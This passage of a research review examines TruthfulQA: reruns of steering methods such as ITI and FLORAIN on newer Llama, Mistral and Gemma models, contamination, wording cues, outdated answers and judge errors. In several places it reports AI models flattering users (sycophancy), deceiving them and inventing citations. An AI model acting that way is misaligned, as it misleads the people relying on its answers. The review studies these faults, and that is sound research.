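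*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) is therefore useful, because it tests several methods on three generations of Llama under one procedure. The paper's own method, FLORAIN, works on a single layer. For each training question, it describes the region where the activations of true answers lie as a many-dimensional ellipsoid, and moves that region away from those of false answers. It then learns a function that shifts activations towards such regions. The size and direction of the shift depend on the activation, whereas ITI adds the same vector every time.

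| Model | Unmodified | ITI | FLORAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 21.2% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Alpaca | 30.4% | 37.7% | 38.6% |
| Vicuna | 38.2% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 51.9% | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.9% | 35.9% | 36.8% |

FLORAIN's gain was 10.3 points on the original LLaMA, 8.8 on Llama 2 and 3.9 on Llama 3. Llama 2 started much higher than Llama 3 and still gained more, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller gains on newer models. As a share of the distance to 100%, the gains were 13%, 18% and 6%. The models also differ in size and post-training, and all of them came out after TruthfulQA, so the comparison provides little evidence about contamination.

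The Alpaca result is the most surprising. ITI's gain in the combined score, the best-known gain in this field, fell from 32.6 points in the original paper to 7.3 in the rerun, although Jiang, So and colleagues say they used the original settings. Their different judges may explain some of the drop, but ITI also seems to have altered the model much less, since the KL divergence was 0.14 in the rerun and 0.61 in the original.

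Prompting with 50 sample questions and answers again did well. It raised LLaMA-7B's score to 36.1%, ahead of both steering methods, and Llama 2's to 56.0%, slightly behind them. The corresponding Llama 3 results are doubtful because several match those for LLaMA-7B to two decimal places, probably through a copying error.

### Reruns on newer chat models

The older methods have done worse in other reruns. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ITI, DoLa and its own steering method on six chat models, with GPT-4 as judge. The table gives the combined scores.

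| Chat model | Unmodified | ITI | DoLa | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.6% | 43.1% | 45.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.8% | 47.4% | 50.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 74.4% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 70.0% | 64.3% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.3% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 73.4% |

ITI lowered the score of four of the six models. DoLa changed scores by between -2 and +3 points and lowered MC1 on every model. Researchers who propose a new method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the methods they compare it with, so these results probably understate how well ITI and DoLa can work.

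Sun, whose own method also failed, got similar results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best of seven DoLa settings lost 1.0 point on 200 questions, and the best of four ITI strengths lost 2.0 points on 100. Each loss is two questions, too few to show that the method does harm. The tests also differed from the originals, because Sun had to rewrite DoLa, whose official code doesn't run on Llama 3, and tried ITI only at strengths up to 5, whereas Li and colleagues used 15. Still, a gain close to the original ones would probably have shown up. Adding a little randomness to the model's choice of words worked better than either method, raising the score by 2.0 points on 100 questions.

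One likely reason for ITI's losses is that it steers every answer with the same strength. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that this can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and describes a method that leaves an answer alone if a classifier judges it correct. Better models have more correct answers to lose this way, and Mistral already answered most questions well without ITI.

Wang and colleagues give another reason. When they plotted the shift from a false to a true answer for each question in Llama 2, some of the shifts pointed against the average direction. Their method, TruthFlow, therefore uses a separate small network trained to produce a different shift for each question. It then keeps only the part of that shift that lies along the main directions, usually 10 to 20, in which true and false answers differed during training.

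TruthFlow's second step, keeping only the main directions, seems to matter at least as much as its first, making question-specific shifts. On Llama 3, the first step alone raised the combined score from 48.0% to 48.2%, and adding the second raised it to 61.2%. On Gemma 2, the two steps added 6.4 and 8.7 points. The choice of layer also mattered, since two of the five layers that Wang and colleagues tried on Llama 3 gave scores below the unmodified model's. If they chose the layer by its score on the test questions, some of TruthFlow's gain comes from that choice.

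On the newer models, as on LLaMA-7B, changing the prompt often worked better than altering the model's internals. In Sun's tests, prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised the score by 12.0 points on 200 questions. Having the model criticise and revise its own answer raised it by 3.1 points on the whole test, but lowered it by 3.9 points when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the same answers.

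### Fitting a method on the test

Most of these methods learn from TruthfulQA itself, to varying degrees, so they can leak test material into the results even if the baseline model is uncontaminated.

| Method | What researchers set using TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Helpful prompt | Nothing |
| DoLa | A choice between two to four ranges of layers |
| ITI | Directions for 48 heads, the number of heads and the strength |
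| FLORAIN | A function for one layer, learned from 326 questions, with settings chosen on 82 more |
| TruthFlow | A separate network, trained on 408 questions |

If researchers fit and test a method on the same 817 questions, they cannot tell whether the improvement is general or the method has absorbed the answers. Li and colleagues avoided this with two-fold cross-validation. They found the directions on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves and combined the results. Jiang, So and colleagues did the same for FLORAIN, while Wang and colleagues trained on one half and tested on the other without swapping.

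The folds leave two smaller leaks. Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength on 81 questions that were also part of the final test. Those two numbers can hold little information about the answers, so this probably matters little. The second leak is harder to dismiss, because the same three people wrote both halves of TruthfulQA, using the same kinds of trick question and wording the true answers in similar ways. A method can learn these patterns from one half and benefit from them on the other. By Chai and colleagues' definition, training on half of a test and reporting results on the rest is a form of contamination.

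Using an older model as the baseline does not remove this problem. If a researcher fitted ITI to GPT-J on half of the questions, anything ITI learned about the test's style would still count towards the gain.

Whether steering works also depends on how much data it is fitted on. *LinEAS* (2025) compares two steering methods on small Qwen and Gemma models. With 1,024 training samples, the methods raised MC1 by up to almost 5 points and MC2 by up to 7. With only 32, an earlier method called Lin-AcT lowered two Qwen models' scores below their unsteered levels. It also ruined Gemma-2-2B's performance on MMLU, which the researchers included to detect this kind of damage. A method fitted on only a few new, uncontaminated questions may therefore fail for lack of data.

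Recent studies rarely use a baseline model that predates TruthfulQA. *Steer2Edit* (2026), for example, reports truthfulness results on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are small but were released in 2024. Jiang, So and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2 Large, but only to test whether FLORAIN reduces toxic language. None of the steering studies described here measures how TruthfulQA scores change on GPT-2, GPT-J or Pythia. Such a test would take little compute and would rule out memorised test answers as an explanation for the baseline score.

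### Transfer to other tests

Researchers can test whether a method has learned more than patterns specific to TruthfulQA by fitting it there and then applying it, unchanged, to other datasets. Li and colleagues did this for ITI with LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and MMLU. For the first two, the model had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. ITI raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These modest gains suggest that the directions ITI uses carry some information that isn't specific to TruthfulQA.

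Wang and colleagues got the opposite result when they had Llama 3 write its own answers. They also used HaluEval, which pairs questions with right answers and with wrong ones that ChatGPT made up. The table gives the share of truthful answers.

| Test | Unmodified | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.7% | 25.8% | 36.8% |
| Natural Questions | 57.8% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 64.0% | 58.6% | 64.9% |

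ITI lowered the share on all three tests, by 5 to 11 points. The two studies used different models, and ranking two given answers is easier than writing one, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But people mostly use language models to write answers, so the second study is more relevant in practice.

DoLa, which relies much less on TruthfulQA, transferred better within the LLaMA family. Chuang and colleagues found gains of 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning. These gains required switching to a lower range of layers, so even DoLa needs some adjustment for each new kind of question.

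TruthFlow improved scores on the three new tests by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, though Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. On the half of TruthfulQA held back for testing, the same method had raised Llama 3's share of truthful answers by 12.5 points.

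## Faults in the tests that a clean model does not remove

GPT-J was released before TruthfulQA, so memorised answers cannot explain a gain over a GPT-J baseline. The gain can still be misleading, because the questions, the reference answers or the marking may favour the modified model for reasons unrelated to truth.

### Questions chosen because GPT-3 failed them

GPT-3 is uncontaminated by TruthfulQA, but the test puts it at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues dropped the draft questions that it consistently answered correctly and kept 437 others. As a result, almost any change to its answers can look like an improvement.

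Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 draft questions correctly, and the researchers drop those 40 and publish the other 60, on which the model scores zero. Someone then changes the prompt, which makes the model no more truthful overall but changes which questions it gets right. It now fails 10 of the dropped questions and answers 10 of the published ones correctly. It still gets 40 of the 100 drafts right, but its score on the published test rises from zero to almost 17%. The 10 new errors don't lower that score because they are on dropped questions.

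The real filter was less strict, but its effect shows in the average truth scores, which run from 0 to 1. The filtered column below is calculated from the averages Lin and colleagues report for all questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones.

| Model and prompt | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 0.144 | 0.284 |
| GPT-3, no prompt | 0.240 | 0.315 |
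| GPT-3, blog post prompt | 0.326 | 0.380 |
| GPT-3, helpful prompt | 0.578 | 0.595 |
| GPT-J, default prompt | 0.238 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2, default prompt | 0.289 | 0.298 |

Removing the prompt raises GPT-3's score by 0.096 on the filtered questions, about three times as much as on the others. Greater room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference, because the gain is 11% of the distance to a perfect score on the filtered questions and 4% on the others. GPT-J and GPT-2 show much smaller gaps between the columns, so they are fairer baselines than GPT-3 on the full test.

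Researchers can easily check for this effect, because the published file labels each question as adversarial (filtered) or non-adversarial.

The filter might also have favoured questions that GPT-3 fails because of odd phrasing. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered "China" when asked where fortune cookies originated, but correctly answered "the United States" when the question was about chocolate chip cookies. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well on these control questions, so phrasing is probably not the main cause of their low scores. The controls can also help test an intervention. If a method raises the TruthfulQA score but lowers the control score, it may have made the model more likely to reject common answers rather than more truthful.

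### Guessing the answer without the question

Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple procedure could in theory answer 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions. The first of its two tricks is to eliminate any option that would make another one true, since only one option is correct. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" can't be the only correct option if another says that water can be turned into wine. The second trick is to choose the odd one out, such as the one option saying that nothing happens when the others all describe misfortunes. When they had a Gemini model apply both tricks to 256 questions, it scored 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

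A model can use these tricks only if it sees the options together, so the weakness mainly affects the later practice of listing the options in the prompt.

The test's creators responded with the two-option version. They chose each false answer by hand and tried to match it to the true one in format and length. They also compared models' scores on the old and new versions, found them closely related, and concluded that models had probably not exploited the tricks much. One of their reasons is that nearly all the models did better with two options, although extra options should have helped a model that used the tricks. This is weak evidence because guessing alone earns 50% on the new version, so a model could have gained from the tricks on the old version and still scored lower on it.

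The new version has its own shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on half of the test to choose between the two options without seeing the question, and it scored 83% on the other half (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). Some of this accuracy must come from knowledge, since nobody needs the question to see that "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false.

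Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, therefore used a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It sees only six features of an answer's wording:

- the number of negation words, such as "no" and "not";
- whether the answer opens with a negation;
- the share of hedging words, such as "might" and "usually";
- the number of words;
- the average word length;
- how varied the words are.

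They tested the classifier on the 790 pairs of answers in the two-option version, keeping both answers to each question together when splitting the data for training and testing. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, and its AUC was 0.715. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the two negation features, without which the AUC fell to 0.592. The table shows how many of the 790 true and 790 false answers contain each of the three most predictive words.

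| Word | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |

Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. That is a reasonable defence of the individual questions, but the pattern across the whole test still lets a model raise its score by giving more negative answers.

### A version with fewer wording cues

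Namjoo and colleagues also made a version in which the cues barely work. They give each pair i a score for how strongly it follows the general pattern:

b = Σ |β_f| × |Δ_f|, summed over the features f whose gap in this pair points the same way as in the whole dataset.

Here Δ_f is the difference between the true and false answers on feature f, in units of the feature's usual spread, and β_f is the classifier's weight for that feature. They remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is at most 0.53. Then they put back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC above that limit. This leaves 476 pairs, on which the classifier has an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%.

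The smaller test ranks 14 open models much as the full test does, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. But the pruning changed the mix of subjects. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the largest category, misconceptions, but only 6 of the 22 on superstitions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition. Superstition questions often have a true answer of the form "nothing happens", so removing the cue also removes many legitimate questions. Researchers should be suspicious of a gain that disappears on the 476 pairs, but they should check whether it disappears within each category or only because the mix is different.

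### How an intervention can learn to say no

Steering methods such as ITI find their direction by subtracting the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. A simplified model shows how negation gets in. Suppose that truth adds a vector τ to the activation, that opening with a negation adds another vector ν, and that everything else averages out. The steering direction is then

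θ = τ + [P(negation | true) − P(negation | false)] ν.

According to the project page for *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. With these percentages, θ = τ + 0.19ν. If the model represents negation much more strongly than truth, even 0.19ν could account for much of the effect. Pushing the activations along θ would then make the model say "no" more often, which would often be correct on TruthfulQA.

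Fine-tuning carries the same risk. A model trained to prefer the true answer in each pair can reduce its training error partly by making "No" a more likely first word. Hedging is a smaller concern in these pairs, because removing the hedging feature hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. Hedging matters more when a judge rewards caution.

Namjoo and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They trained classifiers on the internal states of nine models, using either all the TruthfulQA pairs or the 476 pruned ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers contained negations and hedges and the true ones were plain assertions.

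| Model supplying the internal states | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 pruned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |

Chance is 50%, so the first three classifiers in the middle column did worse than guessing, as one would expect if they had learned the cues. Pruning brought a statistically significant improvement for five of the nine models, but made no significant difference to any of them on another 131 pairs with natural wording, where the cues were not reversed. The reversed false answers are rather strange (the instructions for writing them gave "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads" as a good example), but both sets of classifiers were tested on the same sentences. The experiment shows that classifiers like those ITI uses to select attention heads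 can learn wording, though Namjoo and colleagues did not steer any model with them.

Research on faulty steering data supports the same conclusion, though only by analogy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the data for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, with faulty examples. Steering usually still worked when 10–20% of the pairs were faulty. Swapping the labels mostly shortened the steering vector, which a researcher can correct by raising the steering strength. Pairs that showed a second behaviour did more damage, because they changed the vector's direction and added that behaviour to the model's answers. A cue such as negation resembles a second behaviour because it pushes the vector in the same direction across many pairs.

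Anderson and colleagues reduced most of the damage with an averaging method that gives less weight to unusual examples. This method would probably not help much with TruthfulQA, because negation is common in its true answers.

Newly written data can have similar problems. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) examines a procedure in which one model writes an ordinary answer and another edits it to add the trait that the researcher wants to steer. The ordinary answer may already have a trait such as hallucination, in which case the two answers don't show the intended contrast.

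Researchers can check for wording effects in three ways. Before fitting a method, they can run the six-feature classifier on the pairs. Afterwards, they can count how often the model's answers contain "no", "not" or "nothing" with and without the intervention. They can also test the method on questions whose true answer is affirmative, where the model should improve if it has become more truthful and get worse if it has only learned to deny things.

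### Answers that have gone out of date

Some TruthfulQA questions have answers that change, such as the one asking when the most recent pandemic occurred. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, had a language model pick out such questions, then searched the web in July 2025 for current answers. They classified 19.58% of TruthfulQA (about 160 questions) as time-sensitive and found that 36.88% of those (about 59 questions, or roughly 7% of the test) had an outdated reference answer.

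The true share may well be lower. In a manual check, the language model found every time-sensitive question but also flagged some that weren't, and the web search was right about 90% of the time. Turner read 256 of the questions and thought the answers to only about 15 (6%) had a plausible chance of changing, while Jiang, Chang and colleagues classified 20% as time-sensitive.

Outdated reference answers penalise a model more if its knowledge is more current. GPT-4o-mini lost the point for giving the current answer on 23.13% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 8.13% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These losses lowered their scores on the whole test by about 4.5 and 1.6 percentage points.

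Outdated reference answers favor an old baseline model, because it learned from text of about the same age. This matters most in tests of retrieval. If GPT-J uses a search engine and replaces an outdated answer with the current one, its score falls even though its answer is now true. With 59 outdated questions, the measured gain from retrieval could be up to 7 points too low. The error would reach 7 points only if GPT-J always gave the old answer without search and the search always found the new one.

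Researchers can expose the problem by recalculating the gain without the time-sensitive questions. For a retrieval method, they should also update the reference answers, because otherwise they would leave out the questions on which search is most useful.

### Formats that hide what small models know

A small model may know an answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this idea from research on children, who often understand a word before they can say it. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of task, each in a demanding format and an easier one.

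| Task | Demanding format | Easier format |
|---|---|---|
| Number patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Predicting a word | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
| Judging grammar | Ask which sentence is correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

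For the tasks scored by accuracy, they measured the cost of the demanding format as a difference in log odds:

gap = log[p_easy / (1 − p_easy)] − log[p_hard / (1 − p_hard)],

where p is the share of correct answers. The gap generally shrank as models grew. The effect was statistically significant on every task except the puzzles.

Hu and Frank found a similar pattern within a single model. They tested the open model OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The easier format revealed both abilities earlier. On word prediction, the directly measured probability soon levelled off at a high value, while performance on the explicit question kept rising. A researcher who used only the question would have concluded that the model was still learning to predict words, when it was mostly learning to handle the question.

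If truthfulness tests work the same way, a method that only helps a small model handle the format will seem to make it more truthful. Examples in the prompt and instruction training could both have this effect. A large model that already handles the format well would then gain less, and researchers could mistake the difference for evidence that contamination had masked the method's effect on the large model.

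Hu and Frank's results are limited evidence about truthfulness tests. They included no such test, and the puzzles, which are the most like TruthfulQA because a tempting answer competes with the right one, gave the weakest result. Pythia, the family most useful as a clean baseline, was also an exception, since its gap changed little with size. The format still appears to have lowered Pythia's scores, because none of the Pythia models did appreciably better than chance when asked which of two sentences was grammatical.

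The remedy is to measure the gain in two formats, for example by having the model write answers and by comparing the probabilities of the reference answers. Easy questions in the same format also help. If a baseline model can't choose between two options when it has surely learned the answer, its score on harder questions is weak evidence about truthfulness.

### Errors by automatic judges

Written answers need a judge, and an automatic judge can score one style of answer higher than another. Lin and colleagues' trained judge was accurate on average, but it agreed with people on 96.2% of GPT-3's answers under the default prompt and only 79.8% of its longer answers under the blog post prompt. The table compares the shares of answers that people and the judge marked as truthful.

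| GPT-3 prompt | People | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| None | 28.9% | 27.3% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 40.5% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 57.2% |

Switching from the default prompt to the blog post prompt raised truthfulness by 19.9 points according to the judge's marks and by 15.3 according to the human marks. GPT-3 is clean, so the extra 4.6 points are marking error. Lin and colleagues also found that their automatic markers struggled with qualified or indirect answers and were strongly biased towards calling long answers informative. A method that lengthens answers can therefore raise the combined score without adding anything true.

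A short calculation shows when such errors matter. Let t be the true share of truthful answers, s the chance that the judge accepts a truthful answer, and e the chance that it accepts a false one. The measured share is

st + e(1 − t).

If the shares of truthful answers (s) and false answers (e) that the judge marks as truthful stay the same, the judge's errors only shrink the measured gain. With s = 0.9 and e = 0.05, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.5. But if the intervention changes the style of the answers and so changes s or e, the judge can report a gain where there is none. Suppose 40% of the answers are truthful before and after, but the new style makes false answers more convincing, so e rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The measured share of truthful answers then rises from 39% to 45%, although the true share is unchanged.

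Giving the judge a reference answer greatly improves its marking, at least in mathematics. Chandak and colleagues measured how well several ways of marking agreed with a rule-based check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it compared them with the reference answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 on the comparison. They also found that judges without reference answers agreed poorly with people on two tests of academic knowledge.

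TruthfulQA has reference answers but would be harder to mark this way because a question can have many acceptable replies. About 80% of the answers that Lin and colleagues marked by hand closely matched a reference answer. Most of the rest were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, which small models often produce.

The most direct check is to have people mark a random sample of answers from both conditions, without knowing which condition each answer came from, and compare the judge's error rates with and without the intervention. Even then, a gain of two or three points could depend on who did the marking, because Lin and colleagues estimate that readers who knew the rules would disagree with 2–6% of their evaluations.

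## Whether results on old or small models hold for current systems

An old baseline model can show that a truthfulness method works without help from memorised test answers. To learn whether it also works on current systems, researchers have to repeat the experiment on them and see how much of the effect remains. Few have done this for truthfulness methods, but a recent project did it for 50 other findings about language models.

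### Fifty published findings, rerun on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers. The models were released between July 2024 and September 2026 and include large and small models with open and closed weights. For each finding, they divided the effect on each model by the effect in the original paper, then fitted a trend line to these ratios by release date. They called a finding expired if the line's value at the end of September 2026 was a fifth or less.

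By this rule, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) had persisted, and three (6%) had grown stronger. Most of the fading happened within 15 months of publication. Because the rule depends on the trend line, a finding can count as expired while the effect is still strong in some individual models.

Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception no longer held for newer models. These models have largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it, but they tailor their praise to the user's preferences more than older models did. A researcher who retested only the first behavior would wrongly conclude that sycophancy was disappearing.

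The automatic judges that truthfulness studies rely on now have a weaker preference for longer answers, which should reduce one of the marking errors found in older studies. However, their preference for their own output has grown stronger, so a model may be a poor choice for marking its own answers.

Invented references are the clearest example of a fault that has nearly disappeared. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation. However, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found less steady progress. It tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-4o models did much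 better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue, and GPT-5.1 still had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. The two results are compatible, since GPT-5.1 is older than the models Queen and Zou tested and legal citations may be harder. But they show that "current models" can be too broad a category for claims about invented references.

Queen and Zou's examples of expired and weakened findings describe faults and habits of models. None is a claim that a method improves a model, so the 44% figure does not estimate how many truthfulness interventions would fail on newer systems. The figure is still indirectly relevant to those interventions, because an intervention cannot correct a fault that a model no longer has.

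### The same rule applied to truthfulness methods

Some of the reruns described earlier provide a rough version of this test for interventions. The table compares gains in the combined truth and informativeness score. DoLa is the decoding method that contrasts a model's layers, and ITI and FLORAIN are steering methods.

| Method | Gain on LLaMA-7B | Gain on newer models | Fraction remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
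| DoLa, rerun by other researchers | 13.9 points | 0.7 (average of six chat models) | 0.05 |
| ITI, rerun by other researchers | 11.8 points | −1.9 (average of the same six) | below 0 |
| ITI, one team throughout | 5.3 points | 3.0 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.57 |
| FLORAIN, one team throughout | 10.3 points | 3.9 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.38 |

The gains have disappeared in the first two rows of the table and shrunk in the last two. In the first comparison, the judge and settings changed along with the model, and the team that did the rerun was promoting its own method. The second comparison keeps the procedure constant but includes only one model from the newest generation tested. None of the models in the table is newer than 2024, so neither comparison covers the systems people use now.

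A rerun can also fail for reasons unrelated to the age of the model. When another team repeated the ITI experiment on Alpaca, the same model used in the original experiment, the gain was only 0.22 of the one first reported. A small gain from ITI on a 2026 model could therefore mean either that newer models respond less or that the procedure failed. Rerunning the method on the original model first would help distinguish the two, and this takes little compute with downloadable models of this size.

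### How the size trend on TruthfulQA reversed

TruthfulQA illustrates the risk of extrapolating from old models. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones in most of the families they tested. They attributed this to imitation, since larger models are better at predicting what people write, and people often write down their misconceptions. If so, the problem should have grown worse as developers built larger models.

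Exceptions to the pattern appeared within months. By February 2022 the test's creators had multiple-choice results for InstructGPT, Gopher and Anthropic's models, and all three families improved with size. The improvements were tiny, and each trend was based on three model sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Multiple-choice score, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, smallest version | 125 million | 26% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 27.3% |
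| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 28.5% |
| Anthropic's model trained on human preferences | 52 billion | about 31% |

InstructGPT had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-Neo and scored 2.5 points higher. If InstructGPT's trend had continued in a straight line, a model with a billion times as many parameters as GPT-3 would have scored only 48%. The test's creators gave that calculation as an illustration and expected faster progress, which soon came. In 2023 Li and colleagues measured 33.3% for the unmodified Vicuna, which has seven billion parameters, though they used a different procedure and the test could have been in Vicuna's training data.

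Written answers changed more slowly. Larger versions of WebGPT were no more truthful than smaller ones, though more of their answers were both truthful and informative. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement with size in OpenAI's fuller evaluation. In the 2023 results for the original LLaMA, the largest model scored 8 points higher than the smallest on the stricter combined score.

By January 2025, the test's creators reported that the most capable models often scored highest. Even models without post-training now seemed to improve with size. The creators were less sure how this trend would look for written answers.

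Post-training probably explains much of the change. The test's creators found that chat models scored well above models without post-training that did equally well on general tests such as MMLU. But post-training can't explain all of it, because Gopher improved a little with size without any fine-tuning for truthfulness. Contamination may have contributed in later models, since larger models benefit more from the same leak, but it is unlikely to have affected Gopher, which appeared soon after the test. Filtering the questions with GPT-3 also accounts for part of the original pattern.

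Experiments on clean models accurately described those models but led to the wrong forecast for their successors. The same experiments supported a better forecast about interventions. Lin and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning and retrieval would improve truthfulness more efficiently than increasing model size alone, and early results for InstructGPT and WebGPT agreed. Findings about which interventions help may therefore apply to later models even when findings about model behavior do not, though this is a single example.

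### What a model knows and what it says

One reason a small model's result might not hold for current systems is that the small model never learned the true answer. In their 2025 account, TruthfulQA's creators treat a score on the test as depending on both a model's background knowledge and its tendency to give a true answer when it has one.

Let k be the share of questions whose true answer the model has learned, and r the share of those that it answers truthfully. If it gets all the other questions wrong, its score is kr. Steering can only bring out stored knowledge, so at best it raises r to 1 and adds

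k(1 − r).

Retrieval supplies facts. At best it raises k to 1, and if the model uses the new facts as readily as its own, it adds

(1 − k)r.

The figures below are invented, but the three cases resemble a very small old model, an early model of moderate size, and a current chat model.

| Illustrative model | Knows (k) | Says what it knows (r) | Score | Most that steering can add | Most that retrieval can add |
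|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small, old | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20 | 30 |
| Moderate, little post-training | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| Current | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 9.5 | 4.5 |

Steering can help most in the middle row, where the model has learned a lot but its answers often don't reflect it. The original LLaMA and Alpaca seem to belong there, since Li and colleagues found a gap between what LLaMA-7B stored and what it wrote. The gains reported in 2023 may therefore be specific to a short period when models had learned a lot from the web but developers had not yet trained them to use it reliably in their answers.

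The calculation also suggests that failures like DoLa's on a small GPT-2 are weak evidence of how a method would perform on a model that knows more. But a model that knows little has the most to gain from a search engine, so a large gain from retrieval on GPT-J would probably overstate the benefit for a current system.

### Faults that post-training has already removed

A current chat model has usually had extensive training on human preferences before a researcher applies an intervention. If the intervention teaches behavior the model already learned from that training, it may add almost nothing, even though it works well on a model that has not learned that behavior.

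ITI's poor results on later chat models fit this explanation but don't establish it, because those models differ from Alpaca in several respects besides post-training. A cleaner test would apply the same intervention to one open model at several stages of its post-training. If the gain shrank from one stage to the next, the extra training would be the likely cause, because the model's size and most of its knowledge would have stayed the same.

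An experiment at Anthropic came close to this design. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some initial training with alignment material but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scored 72%.

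The result shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can produce much of the improvement that a far larger programme does on these measures. It doesn't show that the same data would help the released model, which already scored higher without it. A developer would want to know whether it does before adopting the method. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement persists after extensive training on other tasks, which current models normally go through.

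### Scores near the ceiling

Even if an intervention still works, a high baseline score can make the gain hard to see. Suppose a method corrects a quarter of a model's errors on TruthfulQA. It would correct about 123 answers for a model that gets 60% of the 817 questions wrong, but only about ten for a model that gets 5% wrong. The second model's score would rise by only 1.25 points, which is less than the disagreement Lin and colleagues expected among informed readers.

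In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, a developer who blogs as NinjaHawk (2026) checked whether Claude Opus 5.5 got worse after its release. The model answered about 93% of 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge correctly on the first attempt. NinjaHawk asked each question four times, and the model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. NinjaHawk then kept 78 questions that the model sometimes missed and ran them daily. Even with roughly 780 answers in each ten-day period, the standard error of a change was 1.8 points, so a real change would have to be about 3.5 points on those questions to stand out.

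This way of selecting questions would be wrong for a truthfulness study because it drops the ones the model always answers incorrectly. Misconceptions that a model repeats every time are the ones an intervention should correct.

Chen and colleagues dealt with different starting points by reporting how much of the available improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

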